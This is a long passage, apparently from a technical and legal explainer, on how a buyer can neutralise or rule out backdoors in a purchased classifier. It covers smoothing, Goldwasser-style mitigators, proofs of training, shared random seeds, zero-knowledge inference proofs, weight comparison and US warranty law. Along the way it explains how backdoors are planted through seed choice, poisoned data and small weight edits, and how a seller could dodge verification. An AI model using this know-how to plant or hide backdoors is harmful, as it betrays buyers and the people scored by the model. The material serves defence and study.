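The bank can also leave the weights alone and change how it uses the model. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method closely related to randomized smoothing, for models that output a score between −1 and 1. Instead of taking the most common answer for the noisy copies, the bank averages their scores. If $h$ is the seller's model and $t$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $d$ input numbers, the cleaned model is

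$$\tilde{h}(x) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[h(x+t)\big].$$

Their immunization theorem gives two guarantees. The first limits how quickly the cleaned score can change between two inputs:

$$|\tilde{h}(x) - \tilde{h}(y)| \leq \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

The second limits the loss of accuracy. If the error is the average distance between a model's score and the true score, then

$$\text{error}(\tilde{h}) \leq \text{error}(h) + 2L\sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

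The first guarantee holds for every model, including a malicious one. The second requires that the true scores have Lipschitz constant $L$, so that similar inputs have similar true scores, and that the inputs be spread evenly over some region. More noise strengthens the first guarantee but weakens the second, because averaging also blurs real differences between applicants.

The two guarantees are hard to satisfy together at ordinary sizes. For an input of 10,000 bits and a true score with $L$ = 0.001, averaging with $\sigma$ = 0.5 adds at most 0.1 to the error. But the first guarantee then keeps two scores within 0.25 of each other only if their inputs are within 0.033 of each other, and flipping a single bit moves the input by 1. Covering one flipped bit would take $\sigma$ = 15.4, which would raise the bound on the added error to 3.1. That bound is useless because no error can exceed 2.

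These are worst-case bounds, so the method may do better in practice. Since the first guarantee needs no assumptions, the bank can choose $\sigma$ and measure the cleaned model's accuracy on held-out applications. Averaging about 1,060 noisy copies brings the result within 0.1 of the exact average with 99% confidence, however long the input is.

The method fails if the planted change is much larger than the noise, and a seller who knows $\sigma$ can design a trigger that large. Noise would ordinarily ruin a hidden signature, since one wrong bit makes it invalid. But the seller can store the signature in an error-correcting code, whose redundant bits let the check recover the original even if some bits are wrong. The bank would need more noise to defeat this, and that much noise might make the model useless on honest applications.

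### Correcting a faulty program

Every smoothing method queries the model only near the application being evaluated, and the seller may have corrupted every answer there. The oblivious defence of 2024 instead spreads its queries across the whole population, where an accurate model must be right most of the time.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a program $P$ that adds and subtracts modulo $n$, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by $n$. The program is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

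$$C(x,+,y) = P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

Adding $u$ to one number and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged. Suppose $n$ is 100 and the program wrongly gives 0 for 58 + 77 instead of 35. With $u$ = 36, the user asks for 58 + 36 and gets 94, then asks for 77 − 36 and gets 41. The program adds 94 and 41 to get 135, which leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 100. With $u$ = 90, the intermediate answers are 48 and 87, which also add up to 135.

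Any of the three queries might use a faulty input. If faults are independent, all three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so the user repeats the calculation with new values of $u$ and takes the most common result, without ever learning which inputs are faulty. For large $n$, the chance that correct results fail to form a majority is about 1% after 101 tries and roughly 1 in 40,000 after 301.

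A malicious seller would place the faults deliberately. With $n$ = 100, the seller could make the program wrong whenever the first number is 58, which affects only 1% of inputs. The first step would then fail for every $u$. To prevent this, the 2024 defences use related queries, each of which has the same distribution on its own as a random ordinary input. The seller can't corrupt many of these without making the model inaccurate.

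### What counts as clean

Many models can be accurate on the same task. The 2024 paper treats a backdoor as any method an attacker uses to pick one of them for malicious reasons. This definition covers triggers, whitelists and blacklists.

A cleaning procedure, which the paper calls a mitigator, is secure if its output is close to that of a "canonical" model, which the defender defines without reference to the seller's model. The output is then essentially the same whichever accurate model the seller delivered. The canonical model may still make mistakes, but the seller had no part in choosing them.

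A global mitigator produces a whole clean model. A local mitigator produces a clean answer for a single input, which can take much less computation. The guarantee covers every input, even one that Snoogle has chosen, whereas the theory of recognising triggers at run time required the trigger to be chosen at random. It would therefore protect the tax authority from a secret whitelist, which a robustness certificate can't do. All the mitigators in the paper need only black-box access, so they also work on obfuscated models.

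### Global cleaning for Fourier-heavy labels

Suppose an application consists of yes-or-no fields, coded as +1 and −1. A parity is the product of some of these fields. Any rule for approving applications can be written as a weighted sum of parities. For example, a rule that approves an application if at least two of three fields are favourable is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2x_3.$$

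If the first two fields are +1 and the third is −1, the sum is +1, so the rule approves. A rule is Fourier-heavy at level $\tau$ if every parity in it has a weight of size at least $\tau$. All four weights here have size ½, so this rule is Fourier-heavy at level $\tau$ = ½.

The global mitigator works as follows:

1. The bank queries the seller's model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the parities that have a large weight in the model.
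2. For each of these parities, the bank estimates the correct weight from its own labelled applications.
3. The bank adds up the weighted parities and takes the sign of the total as its decision.

The algorithm takes only the list of parities from the seller's model. If that model is accurate enough, each parity's weight in it differs from the weight in the true rule by at most $\tau/3$. A parity that belongs to the true rule therefore has a weight of at least $2\tau/3$ in the model, and one that doesn't belong has at most $\tau/3$. The algorithm can separate the two groups, so every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list, except with negligible probability. This gives strong security, because the clean model's distribution is nearly the same whatever the seller did.

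The theorem applies only to very accurate models. In the version for yes-or-no answers, the model's error rate must be at most $(\tau/12)^2$, which is 0.17% for the two-out-of-three rule. Since no weight in such a rule can exceed 1, the theorem cannot cover a model with an error rate above 0.7%. This excludes the bank's 99% accurate classifier and the 90% accurate tax model that the paper uses to introduce the problem.

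The true labels must follow a Fourier-heavy rule equally closely. If even 1% of sound applicants default through bad luck, no rule based on their applications will be accurate enough. Finally, the theorem assumes that every combination of fields is equally common, which isn't true of real loan applications.

### Local cleaning for linear and polynomial labels

The local mitigators apply to models that predict a number. Suppose an applicant's true credit score is close to a linear function of the $n$ numbers on the form, and the forms are spread evenly over a convex region (one with no holes or dents). To score an applicant $x^*$, the bank picks two random forms that lie on a straight line with $x^*$, scores them with the model, and extends the line through those two scores to $x^*$.

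For example, if the model gives 620 to a form at distance 8 from the applicant and 650 to one at distance 10, the score rises by 15 per unit of distance. The applicant's own score should then be 620 − 8 × 15 = 500. Even if Snoogle has arranged for the model to give this applicant 900, the result is the same, because the bank never uses that answer. The bank repeats the process with other pairs and takes the median, so that a minority of corrupted results doesn't determine the score.

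Picking the pairs takes care, because each form must look like a random one. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all random forms are far from $x^*$ and at similar distances from it, so small errors grow when the bank extends the line. If the two scores above had been 621 and 649, each off by one point, the estimate would have been 509, off by nine.

In the theorem, errors can grow by a factor of $20n$. For a form with 100 numbers, getting within 10 points of the canonical score requires a model within 0.005 points of the correct score on most forms. The seller can still choose where in the 10-point margin the answer falls.

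A second version reduces both problems if the noise in the true scores is random rather than chosen by an attacker. The bank estimates any systematic bias the seller has added by comparing the model with some labelled examples, then subtracts it. The seller can then make the answers more variable but can't push an applicant's average score up or down. Up to constants, errors grow by a factor of $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$, which for this form is 63 instead of 100.

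The same approach works if the true score is a polynomial of degree $d$, which can include products of up to $d$ of the numbers. The bank queries $d+1$ points instead of two on a line and fits a curve through them. But errors can now grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$. With 100 numbers and degree 2, that factor is 160,000.

### Assumptions about the world

These methods require the seller's model to be accurate and the true labels to have the right structure. Goldwasser and colleagues treat only the requirement on the labels as a security assumption, because the bank can check the model's accuracy by testing it on random labelled examples.

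Snoogle controls every weight in its model, but it can't change whether credit scores are really linear. The bank therefore doesn't need to trust Snoogle about how it built the model. It does need test data that Snoogle doesn't control, since otherwise Snoogle could influence the labels too. The guarantee holds only if the labels have the assumed structure. For some structures, such as linear labels, the bank may be able to test this with a few examples.

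Checking accuracy can take many tests. For a form with 128 yes-or-no fields and a true rule that takes at most seven questions about them to apply, the global mitigator requires an error rate of no more than 1.7 in a million. By the rule of three, the bank would need about 1.8 million tests without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is within this limit.

### Cleaning compared with training afresh

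The bank can always throw the model away and train its own, which removes any backdoor the seller planted. Cleaning the model is worthwhile only if it costs less. The table compares the two.

| True labels | Cleaning the seller's model | Training afresh |
|---|---|---|
| A rule of degree $\log n$ on $n$ yes-or-no fields | Time grows as a fixed power of $n$ | Time grows roughly as $n^{\log n}$ with a standard method |
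| Linear in $n$ numbers | Basic version needs no labelled examples; the number of queries doesn't depend on $n$ | At least on the order of $n$ labelled examples |
| Polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ numbers | No labelled examples; the number of queries grows in proportion to $d$ | Labelled examples grow as $n$ to a power proportional to $d$ |

The first row shows the largest saving. For 128 fields, $n^{\log n}$ is about $6 \times 10^{14}$, and researchers conjecture that no algorithm can learn all such rules from random examples in time that grows only as a fixed power of $n$. Cleaning is faster because the bank can query the seller's model on inputs of its choice.

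The saving from cleaning is less impressive for linear labels, because a bank with a few hundred reliable labelled examples can fit a linear model with 100 inputs on an ordinary computer. Cleaning would be more useful if each label required, say, an expensive medical test. A degree-2 polynomial in 100 inputs has 5,151 coefficients, so training afresh takes thousands of examples, but cleaning works only if the seller's model is extremely precise.

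For some tasks, no mitigator can take less work than training. If the labels have no pattern, each query reveals one label and nothing about the others. The 2024 paper shows that a bank could then do as well by collecting a similar number of labelled examples. An earlier theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies more broadly that if a method has to work for every possible distribution of inputs, querying a model gives essentially no advantage over learning from random examples.

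### How many real tasks qualify?

Few commercial classifiers seem to meet the conditions. The pixel values of photographs aren't evenly spread over a convex region, and no known low-degree formula recognises a face. Loan decisions come closer, since lenders do use scorecards that add up points, but repayment also depends on luck, not just on the information in the application form. A bank whose data did follow a simple linear formula would also have less reason to hire Snoogle.

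Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence, and the paper contains proofs rather than experiments. They ask whether other kinds of labels, common in real data, would allow similar corrections. They also suggest that a mitigator with access to the weights, or one designed for a particular type of network, might do better than their black-box methods.

In 2026, Choudhary and colleagues cited this work when they urged researchers to invest in defences that neutralise backdoors without detecting them. But even their most accurate image classifier, which was right 98.0% of the time before they added a backdoor, made nearly three times as many mistakes as the global mitigator could tolerate in its best case.

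## Can the seller prove how the model was trained?

Tests, scans, certificates and cleaning all start from the finished model. The bank could instead ask whether the model came from the agreed training process, and Snoogle would then have to supply the evidence. A proof of training is evidence, which others can check, that a model came from a stated algorithm, dataset and source of randomness.

Proof of how the model was trained could get around undetectability, because the theorems are about comparing finished models. **Backdoor** and **Train** are different procedures whose outputs look alike, so an examiner who can check which one the seller ran doesn't need to find a difference in the resulting model.

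### Replaying a training log

The buyer could rerun the whole training program and compare the weights. This takes as much computation as the original training, and even without tampering, two runs can produce slightly different weights because graphics processors add numbers in a varying order. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a variant in which several providers do the same computation on systems that remove these differences, and a referee settles any disagreement. The buyer then needs only one of the providers to be honest.

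Keeping a log and checking parts of it takes less work. Snoogle saves the model's state as training proceeds, and the bank reruns a random selection of steps. If the bank checks each step with a probability of 1%, then by the same calculation as for random tests, it will miss all of 300 false steps about 5% of the time, but it will miss a single false step 99% of the time. A cheating seller therefore has reason to do all the damage in very few steps.

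Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, make this harder by recording a fingerprint of the weights before and after every step. The fingerprint comes from a set of random weighted sums of the weights. They prove that changing only a few weights must change at least one of these sums. The fingerprints go into a signed log that Snoogle can add to but not rewrite. Anyone who knows the starting state can check the log without Snoogle revealing its training method. Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In a reference run with 2 billion weights, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

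The fast version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's computer and signs the log. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge what this program does or extract its code. This is a strong assumption when a dishonest seller owns the machine. The log can rest on cryptographic proofs instead, but they are slower.

A seller could also cheat before training begins. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes an attacker who picks supposedly random initial weights that are close to the final weights they want. A short, genuine training run from there can produce a model the attacker prepared earlier.

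### Proving that a model is nearly the best possible

A log shows how training went. Snoogle could instead try to prove that the result is as good as it should be. The bank can measure a model's error rate, but it can't tell from this whether a better model was possible. If $L(h)$ is the error rate of model $h$ and $H$ is the agreed family of models, the bank wants to know that

$$L(h) \leq \min_{h' \in H} L(h') + \varepsilon.$$

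In 2021, Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff studied interactive proofs of this statement, in which the bank questions Snoogle and checks the replies against its own labelled data. For rules made of a few parities, the bank needs only random labelled examples, even though Snoogle needs labels for inputs it chooses. For some other families, checking takes nearly as many examples as learning. These proofs convince only the bank that took part, and they aren't designed to hide the model. The results are theoretical and don't include estimates of the resources needed for commercial networks.

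A simpler check exists when the training loss has a single lowest point $w^*$, as in logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, then

$$\|w - w^*\| \leq \frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|}{\mu},$$

where $L$ is now the training loss and $\nabla L(w)$ is its gradient at the delivered weights. If the gradient has length 0.001 and $\mu$ is 0.1, the weights are within 0.01 of the best ones. It doesn't matter which random numbers Snoogle started from, because every honest run heads for the same point. *Founding zero-knowledge proof of training on optimum vicinity*, a 2025 paper that *OVIG* (2026) cites, builds a proof of training on closeness to the optimum.

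Neither kind of proof rules out a backdoor. Accuracy is an average over inputs, so a model can be nearly optimal and still let someone with a secret key change its outputs. In a Fourier-feature classifier, the final layer can be exactly optimal for its features even when those features contain the backdoor.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Snoogle first publishes commitments to its data and weights, which are short fingerprints that fix both without revealing them. It then proves that running the agreed program on the committed data produces the committed model. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or weights. This would suit a seller that trained its model on other lenders' customer records.

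To make such a proof, Snoogle rewrites the computation as a long list of equations. Much of a network's computation consists of adding up products, so many proof systems use a method called sumcheck, which verifies a huge sum without recalculating it. For example, suppose Snoogle claims that $f(x,y) = x + 2y + xy$ adds up to 7 over the four cases in which $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1.

1. Snoogle adds up the cases for $y$ and sends the result as a formula in $x$, which is $3x + 2$. The bank checks that $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ give 2 + 5 = 7.
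2. The bank picks a random value for $x$, say 10, for which the formula gives 32. Snoogle replies with a formula for $f(10,y)$, which is $10 + 12y$. The bank checks that $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ give 10 + 22 = 32.
3. The bank picks a random value for $y$, say 5, for which the new formula gives 70. It works out $f(10,5)$ itself and also gets 70.

If the total were false, Snoogle would have to send a false formula at some point. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so checking the formula at a random value from a large enough range almost certainly exposes the lie. A sum of $2^n$ terms takes only $n$ rounds. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime.

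Checking the proof therefore takes little computation, but producing it takes a lot of computation and memory, because the proof has to account for every intermediate number. For one fine-tuning step on a language model with 7 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, though not all at once.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
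|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, an image network | One full training step | About 15 minutes |
| VeriDP | Up to 11.2 million weights | One training example, with noise added for privacy | 0.34–8.5 seconds |
| VFT (2025) | Language model, size not reported | One step of fine-tuning a small add-on | 17–31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | Language models, 3–13 billion weights | One step of fine-tuning a small add-on | 122–249 seconds |

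These figures come from different hardware and security levels, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but they show that proving a full training run is far from practical. At 15 minutes a step, proving a 10,000-step run on VGG-11 would take 104 days. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 1,000 steps of fine-tuning would take between 34 and 69 hours, while the fine-tuning itself would take a few minutes. Checking a proof is fast enough to be practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which describes VFT, reports that a laptop checked the proof of a full run in 181 milliseconds.

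Training is much easier to prove for small models. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), zkPoT is practical for simple models such as logistic regression, and zkDL takes tens of seconds to prove one training step of a model with 10 million weights. Liu and Sharma give a figure of under a second for zkDL. Many loan models have no more than 10 million weights, so such a proof might be practical for the bank.

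Some proofs are faster because they leave out the training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only that a committed model gets a stated score on data that an auditor chooses. The trainer has to commit to the weights before seeing the data, and so can't adjust the model to fit. The proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, the prototype took 131 seconds to prove the parts of the computation it covers. The proof lets the auditor check the accuracy of a model they aren't allowed to see, but it shows no more about backdoors than the same test would on an open model.

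### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a sealed area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. Snoogle could train the model there, and the processor would sign a statement identifying the program it ran and the model it produced. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer's keys could check the signature, and the data would stay inside the sealed area. Xia and colleagues describe this as fast, since the processor does the ordinary computation without having to prove each step. But the buyer has to trust the manufacturer and the design of the sealed area, and a flaw in either could let a seller sign false statements.

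### A perfect proof with the backdoor still in place

All these methods can succeed completely and still miss the Fourier backdoor, which needs only tampered random numbers. They can also miss the 2026 construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, where the dishonest procedure generates the first layer's random numbers differently but otherwise matches the honest one, including every weight update.

If the bank replays Snoogle's log, it starts from a first layer that already contains the key, and every step matches. A zero-knowledge proof that takes the starting weights as given is also valid, and trusted hardware would correctly attest that it ran the right program on the numbers Snoogle supplied. The proof therefore also has to cover where the random numbers came from.

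Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to ensure that the random numbers used in training are properly random. The buyer can supply them, the seller can prove that it drew them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly, if at least one server is honest.

A contract can start by requiring all random numbers to come from a fixed public program that expands a short seed. Snoogle then can't draw the first layer from the layered distribution. It would have to find a seed whose output happens to be layered, and any given seed is so unlikely to work that searching is hopeless.

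But a seller who picks the seed can still try many seeds and choose among the resulting models. Suppose that, with honest training, half of all seeds produce a model that approves a certain borderline applicant, and Snoogle wants to favour ten such people. If their outcomes are independent, about one seed in 1,000 produces a model that approves all ten. Snoogle can train 1,000 models, deliver the one it likes and truthfully prove how it trained that model. The protocol in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* computes the seed from the dataset, but it also lets the trainer add a 32-bit number so that honest trainers can repeat experiments. The trainer can therefore still choose from about 4 billion seeds.

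### The buyer supplies the seed

The simplest remedy is for the bank to pick the seed and send it to Snoogle after Snoogle has finalized the data and the program. With the Fourier backdoor, training never changes the first layer, so the bank needs no proof of training. It can generate the layer from the seed and compare it with the delivered weights. In the 2026 experiment by Collins and colleagues, the layer had 64 × 1,200 = 76,800 weights, which an ordinary computer can generate in a moment. If training changes the layer, the bank needs a replay or a proof that connects the seed to the final weights.

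Letting the bank pick the seed protects the bank but not necessarily anyone else. Like a seller, the bank could try different seeds until it got the model it wanted, for example one that rejects certain customers. A regulator would have reason to want a seed that neither party controls.

### Tossing a coin together

Manuel Blum showed in the early 1980s how two people who don't trust each other can toss a coin by telephone. *Towards reliable and transparent vaccine phase III trials with smart contracts* (2021) gives a version based on hashes. A hash function turns any data into a short string, and finding two inputs that produce the same string is infeasible.

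1. The bank and Snoogle each choose a secret random number $v$ and some extra random digits $n$, and publish the hash $C = H(v \,|\, n)$ of the two joined together.
2. When both hashes are public, each party reveals its $v$ and $n$, and the other checks them against the hash.
3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the bank's number is 1011 and Snoogle's is 0110, the seed is 1101.

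The hash stops either party from changing its number after seeing the other's. If either number is truly random, the seed is too, no matter how the other party chose its number. But whoever reveals second knows the result first and can claim a computer failure to get another try. So Snoogle should reveal first, and a party that refuses to reveal shouldn't get a new toss.

### Using a public source

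The parties can also use random numbers that neither of them produces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a public beacon that releases 512 random bits every minute. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) explains that users can combine the beacon with other sources, so that one honest source is enough. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes the seed from the latest block of a blockchain, which nobody can predict, so a model prepared in advance fails the check. Adding the trainer's identity to the seed helps expose someone who copies the model and claims to have trained it.

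The parties have to agree in advance which minute's beacon value to use. Otherwise Snoogle could choose among the 525,600 values the beacon releases in a year. Snoogle also has to commit to the data, program and settings before that minute. If it can still change the learning rate afterwards, each change gives it another model to choose from.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes ZKAudit, which needs no outside source of randomness. It uses a hash of the committed data as the seed for random numbers and for the order of the training examples. This works well if the bank supplies the data. If Snoogle supplies it, Snoogle can alter an unimportant record, get a new seed and try again.

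Certified randomness doesn't make every model safe. The networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study still have collisions when the seed is certified, but Snoogle can't find them any more easily than an outsider can.

### When the seller also chooses the recipe

So far, the bank has known how it wanted the model trained and has lacked only the computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that verified training covers only this case, and that a seller who also provides the expertise is considerably harder to deal with. A proof of training shows only that Snoogle followed the recipe, so it would still be valid if Snoogle had written a recipe that plants a backdoor.

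- If Snoogle chooses the data, it can include poisoned examples and prove honestly that it trained on them. ZKAudit's description says plainly that the system doesn't prevent data poisoning.
- If Snoogle chooses the architecture, it can include a signature check as one of the components.
- If Snoogle chooses the algorithm, it can choose **Backdoor**. A proof that this algorithm ran correctly is valid and worthless.

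The proof is still useful in these cases because it lets the bank inspect the training program and data instead of the weights. The program may be a few thousand lines of code, which an engineer can read, unlike a million weights. The bank could insist on a published architecture and a standard training library, and ask Snoogle to justify any departure from them. The data are harder to review, but a commitment to the dataset at least stops Snoogle from replacing it later, so if fraud is discovered, an investigator can examine the examples Snoogle really used.

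### What an auditor can check at each level of access

An auditor who can only submit queries can measure accuracy and look for failures, but can't learn anything reliable about training. An auditor who has the weights can also run scanners and certifiers, and can check any layer that should have been generated from a known seed by regenerating it. With training records, the auditor can also examine the data, the settings and the log.

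An outsider who has the final weights and Liu and Sharma's signed log can confirm that the trainer didn't secretly train on the test questions. If the outsider also has the training data, they can confirm that the trainer used a given example, or left it out as promised.

The seller can mislead a buyer by choosing which records to hand over. An auditor with access to staff and infrastructure can look for what is missing. For example, bills for computing time might show that the seller trained 1,000 models and kept records for only one. The auditor can also ask engineers why they restarted a training run. Access logs show who could have changed the weights after training ended, which matters because some backdoors can be added without any training.

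Sellers often refuse this much access to protect their data and methods. ZKAudit offers a compromise, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes in two stages. The provider first commits to the dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request any calculation on the committed material, such as the share of loans in the data from one district. They receive the result with a proof that it is correct, without seeing the records, but they have to know which calculations to request.

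### Is the deployed model the audited one?

An audit is of little use if the bank runs a different model from the one audited. If the bank runs the model itself, it can compare the hash of the file it loads with the hash of the audited file. Changing a single weight changes the hash. The comparison should also cover the surrounding software and number format, since these can change the model's answers too.

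A digital signature on the file also shows who approved it. According to *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, a signed record can list the model's earlier versions and fine-tuning steps. The paper stresses that a signature shows who signed the model and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is safe. If Snoogle planted a backdoor during training and then signed the model, the signature would still be valid. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Microsoft is preparing signatures and origin checks for models on its Foundry platform.

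If Snoogle hosts the model and the bank only sends applications, the bank has no file to hash. Snoogle could pass the audit with one model and answer with another. A zero-knowledge proof of inference prevents this by showing that an answer came from the committed model. Xia and colleagues collected the costs that developers report:

| System | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per answer |
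| zkAgent | GPT-2 | About 0.3 seconds per generated token (a word or part of one) |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens of input |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | About 0.02 seconds per token |

The last figure comes from a company's blog post that no independent reviewers have checked. The bank can wait 22 seconds for a loan decision, so it could demand a proof for every application. If it checks only 300 applications at random, it has a 95% chance of catching a seller who uses the wrong model for 1% of them, but it would probably miss a seller who does so for three favoured customers a year.

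Many of these systems first round the model to whole numbers. The proof then covers only the rounded copy, and a backdoor that depends on the computer's arithmetic could be present in the original but not in the copy. *Sable* (2026) describes a prover for bit-exact inference, which reproduces every digit of the model's calculation. The prover runs on a single graphics processor, but needs 37 gibibytes of the processor's memory for a 4,096-token text and 72 for a 16,384-token text.

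### Comparing a model with its original weights

Many sellers adapt a public model instead of training one from scratch. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that changing fewer than ten units in a language model can plant a backdoor without retraining. The attacker only needs permission to alter the stored weights, which a compromised account or storage system could provide. Microsoft advises comparing every model with its declared original before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Honest fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while this kind of backdoor makes large changes to a few groups of them. Microsoft hasn't seen criminals use the technique.

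The experiments in *Lazare, veni foras* show how much harder it is to detect alterations without the original model. Two AI systems each inspected 114 altered models and 103 unaltered ones, spending up to two hours on each model.

| Auditor | Altered models flagged | Altered models judged clean | Unaltered models flagged | Unaltered models judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
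| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

In the remaining cases, the auditor reached no verdict. GPT-6 Astra rarely raised a false alarm, but it never declared a model clean, so a buyer couldn't use it to approve anything. Claude Opus 5.5 approved models, including 47 that contained a backdoor. In a separate test, a simpler detector based on five measurements of the weights caught 32 of 35 altered models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 others. All the altered models were variants of three originals with the same type of backdoor, so these rates may not apply to other attacks. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam similarly argues in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental changes doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it.

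This applies to the comparison too, because fine-tuning on poisoned examples changes the weights broadly, as honest fine-tuning does. The bank has to get the original from its publisher, preferably with a signature, because a copy from Snoogle could contain the same changes.

If the original is suspect, a perfect match shows only that the bank received a faithful copy. Suppose the publisher of a Fourier-feature model planted a key in the first layer, and Snoogle honestly retrained the final layer on the bank's data. The comparison would show ordinary changes to the final layer and none to the first, and the key would still work. To rule this out, the bank would need evidence of where the publisher's random numbers came from. If the publisher chose its own seed without first committing to the rest of the recipe, it can't later prove that it didn't try different combinations of seed and recipe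 until it found one that suited it.

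## Who bears the risk of a hidden defect under existing law?

Suppose the bank has used Snoogle's loan classifier for a year and now suspects that it contains a backdoor. If the contract doesn't cover backdoors, default legal rules apply. Legislators wrote these rules for defects that somebody eventually finds. In the United States, the bank normally has to prove the defect, and the time limit for suing normally starts at delivery. European rules that apply from December 2026 make proof easier, but only for individuals who suffer certain kinds of harm.

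The outcome also depends on what the seller did and knew, so it helps to compare three sellers:

- A planter, like Snoogle, put the backdoor in deliberately.
- An unwitting reseller obtained a model that already contained a backdoor and passed it on without knowing.
- An honest trainer sold a model that nobody tampered with, but which has natural adversarial examples.

No court appears to have ruled on a backdoor in a trained model, and no legal scholar appears to have applied these rules to undetectable backdoors. The best guides are the statutes, their official comments, and older software cases.

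### Is a classifier "goods"?

Sales law in the United States is mostly state law, but almost every state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which covers sales of goods (roughly, movable things). Service contracts fall under the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case, and buyers get fewer automatic promises about quality.

A classifier is a file of numbers, so it doesn't fit neatly into the legal categories of goods and services. Courts usually ask which of the two a transaction mainly involves. Gottlieb (2015), in *Installation Failure*, notes that they routinely apply this test to software and that the US Supreme Court has never settled the question. Most courts treat ready-made software as goods. In one case that LexBlog describes, the seller of a computer tune-up program argued that it provided a service, and the court disagreed.

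Whether custom software counts as goods is less certain. FindLaw's *Performance Warranties in Computer Contracts* lists older decisions on both sides. A federal court in New York called custom software a service in 1987, and a federal court in Illinois compared custom programming to specially manufactured goods in 1988. Snoogle's training of a classifier specially for the bank looks like a service, although it delivered the result as a finished file, as a seller of goods would. The case for a service is stronger if Snoogle hosts the model and the bank only sends it applications.

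Recent amendments to the UCC deal with mixed transactions. The Washington State Legislature explains that a "hybrid transaction" combines a sale of goods with services or with a licence of other property, and that Article 2 applies if the sale of goods is the main purpose. If it isn't, only the Article 2 provisions that relate primarily to the goods apply, under the wording in a bill before the Massachusetts Legislature. Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets* (2025) reports that New York joined 32 other states and the District of Columbia in adopting the amendments, effective 3 June 2026. The amendments help a bank that buys a computer with the classifier installed, but they don't settle whether a downloaded classifier is goods.

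Whether Article 2 or the common law applies matters even when the model works well. Under Article 2, a buyer can generally reject goods that differ from the contract in any respect, while under the common law, a seller who has substantially done the job usually gets paid. Gottlieb cites the classic example of *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), in which a builder wasn't liable for using a different brand of pipe from the one in the contract because the pipe was just as good.

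Suppose the bank ordered a Fourier-feature model with a first layer generated from the bank's own seed, but Snoogle used a different seed. The model is just as accurate. If it counts as goods, the bank can reject it. If it doesn't, a court that followed the pipe case might decide that the bank had lost nothing, even though the seed was the bank's protection against a planted key. The bank's best reply would be that Snoogle changed the seed deliberately, since courts are less forgiving of deliberate deviations.

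### Which promises come with the model

If Article 2 applies, Snoogle's factual statements about the model become express warranties when they are part of the basis of the bargain. "Right on 99% of applications like yours" and "contains no backdoor" would qualify. "The best loan model on the market" is probably just sales talk.

The bank may also get two implied warranties, which apply even if no one mentions them. One is that goods are merchantable, which a seller warrants if it regularly deals in goods of that kind. According to Open Casebook's *UCC 2-314, -315 and -714 Implied Warranties, Remedy for Breach of Warranty*, merchantable goods must, among other things, pass without objection in the trade and be fit for their ordinary purposes. The official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes, adds that their quality must be comparable to what is generally acceptable in that line of trade.

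A model with a planted backdoor would hardly pass without objection, so both the planter and the unwitting reseller have probably breached this warranty. The reseller's ignorance is no defence, because a warranty is a promise about the goods, not the seller's conduct. An honest trainer whose model has natural adversarial examples is in a better position, because the model is of ordinary quality if other sellers' classifiers have them too. That could change if certified models became standard for loan decisions. Under the comment, price is also an excellent guide to what the seller promised in doubtful cases, so a bank that paid well above the usual price has a better argument that it was buying more than ordinary robustness.

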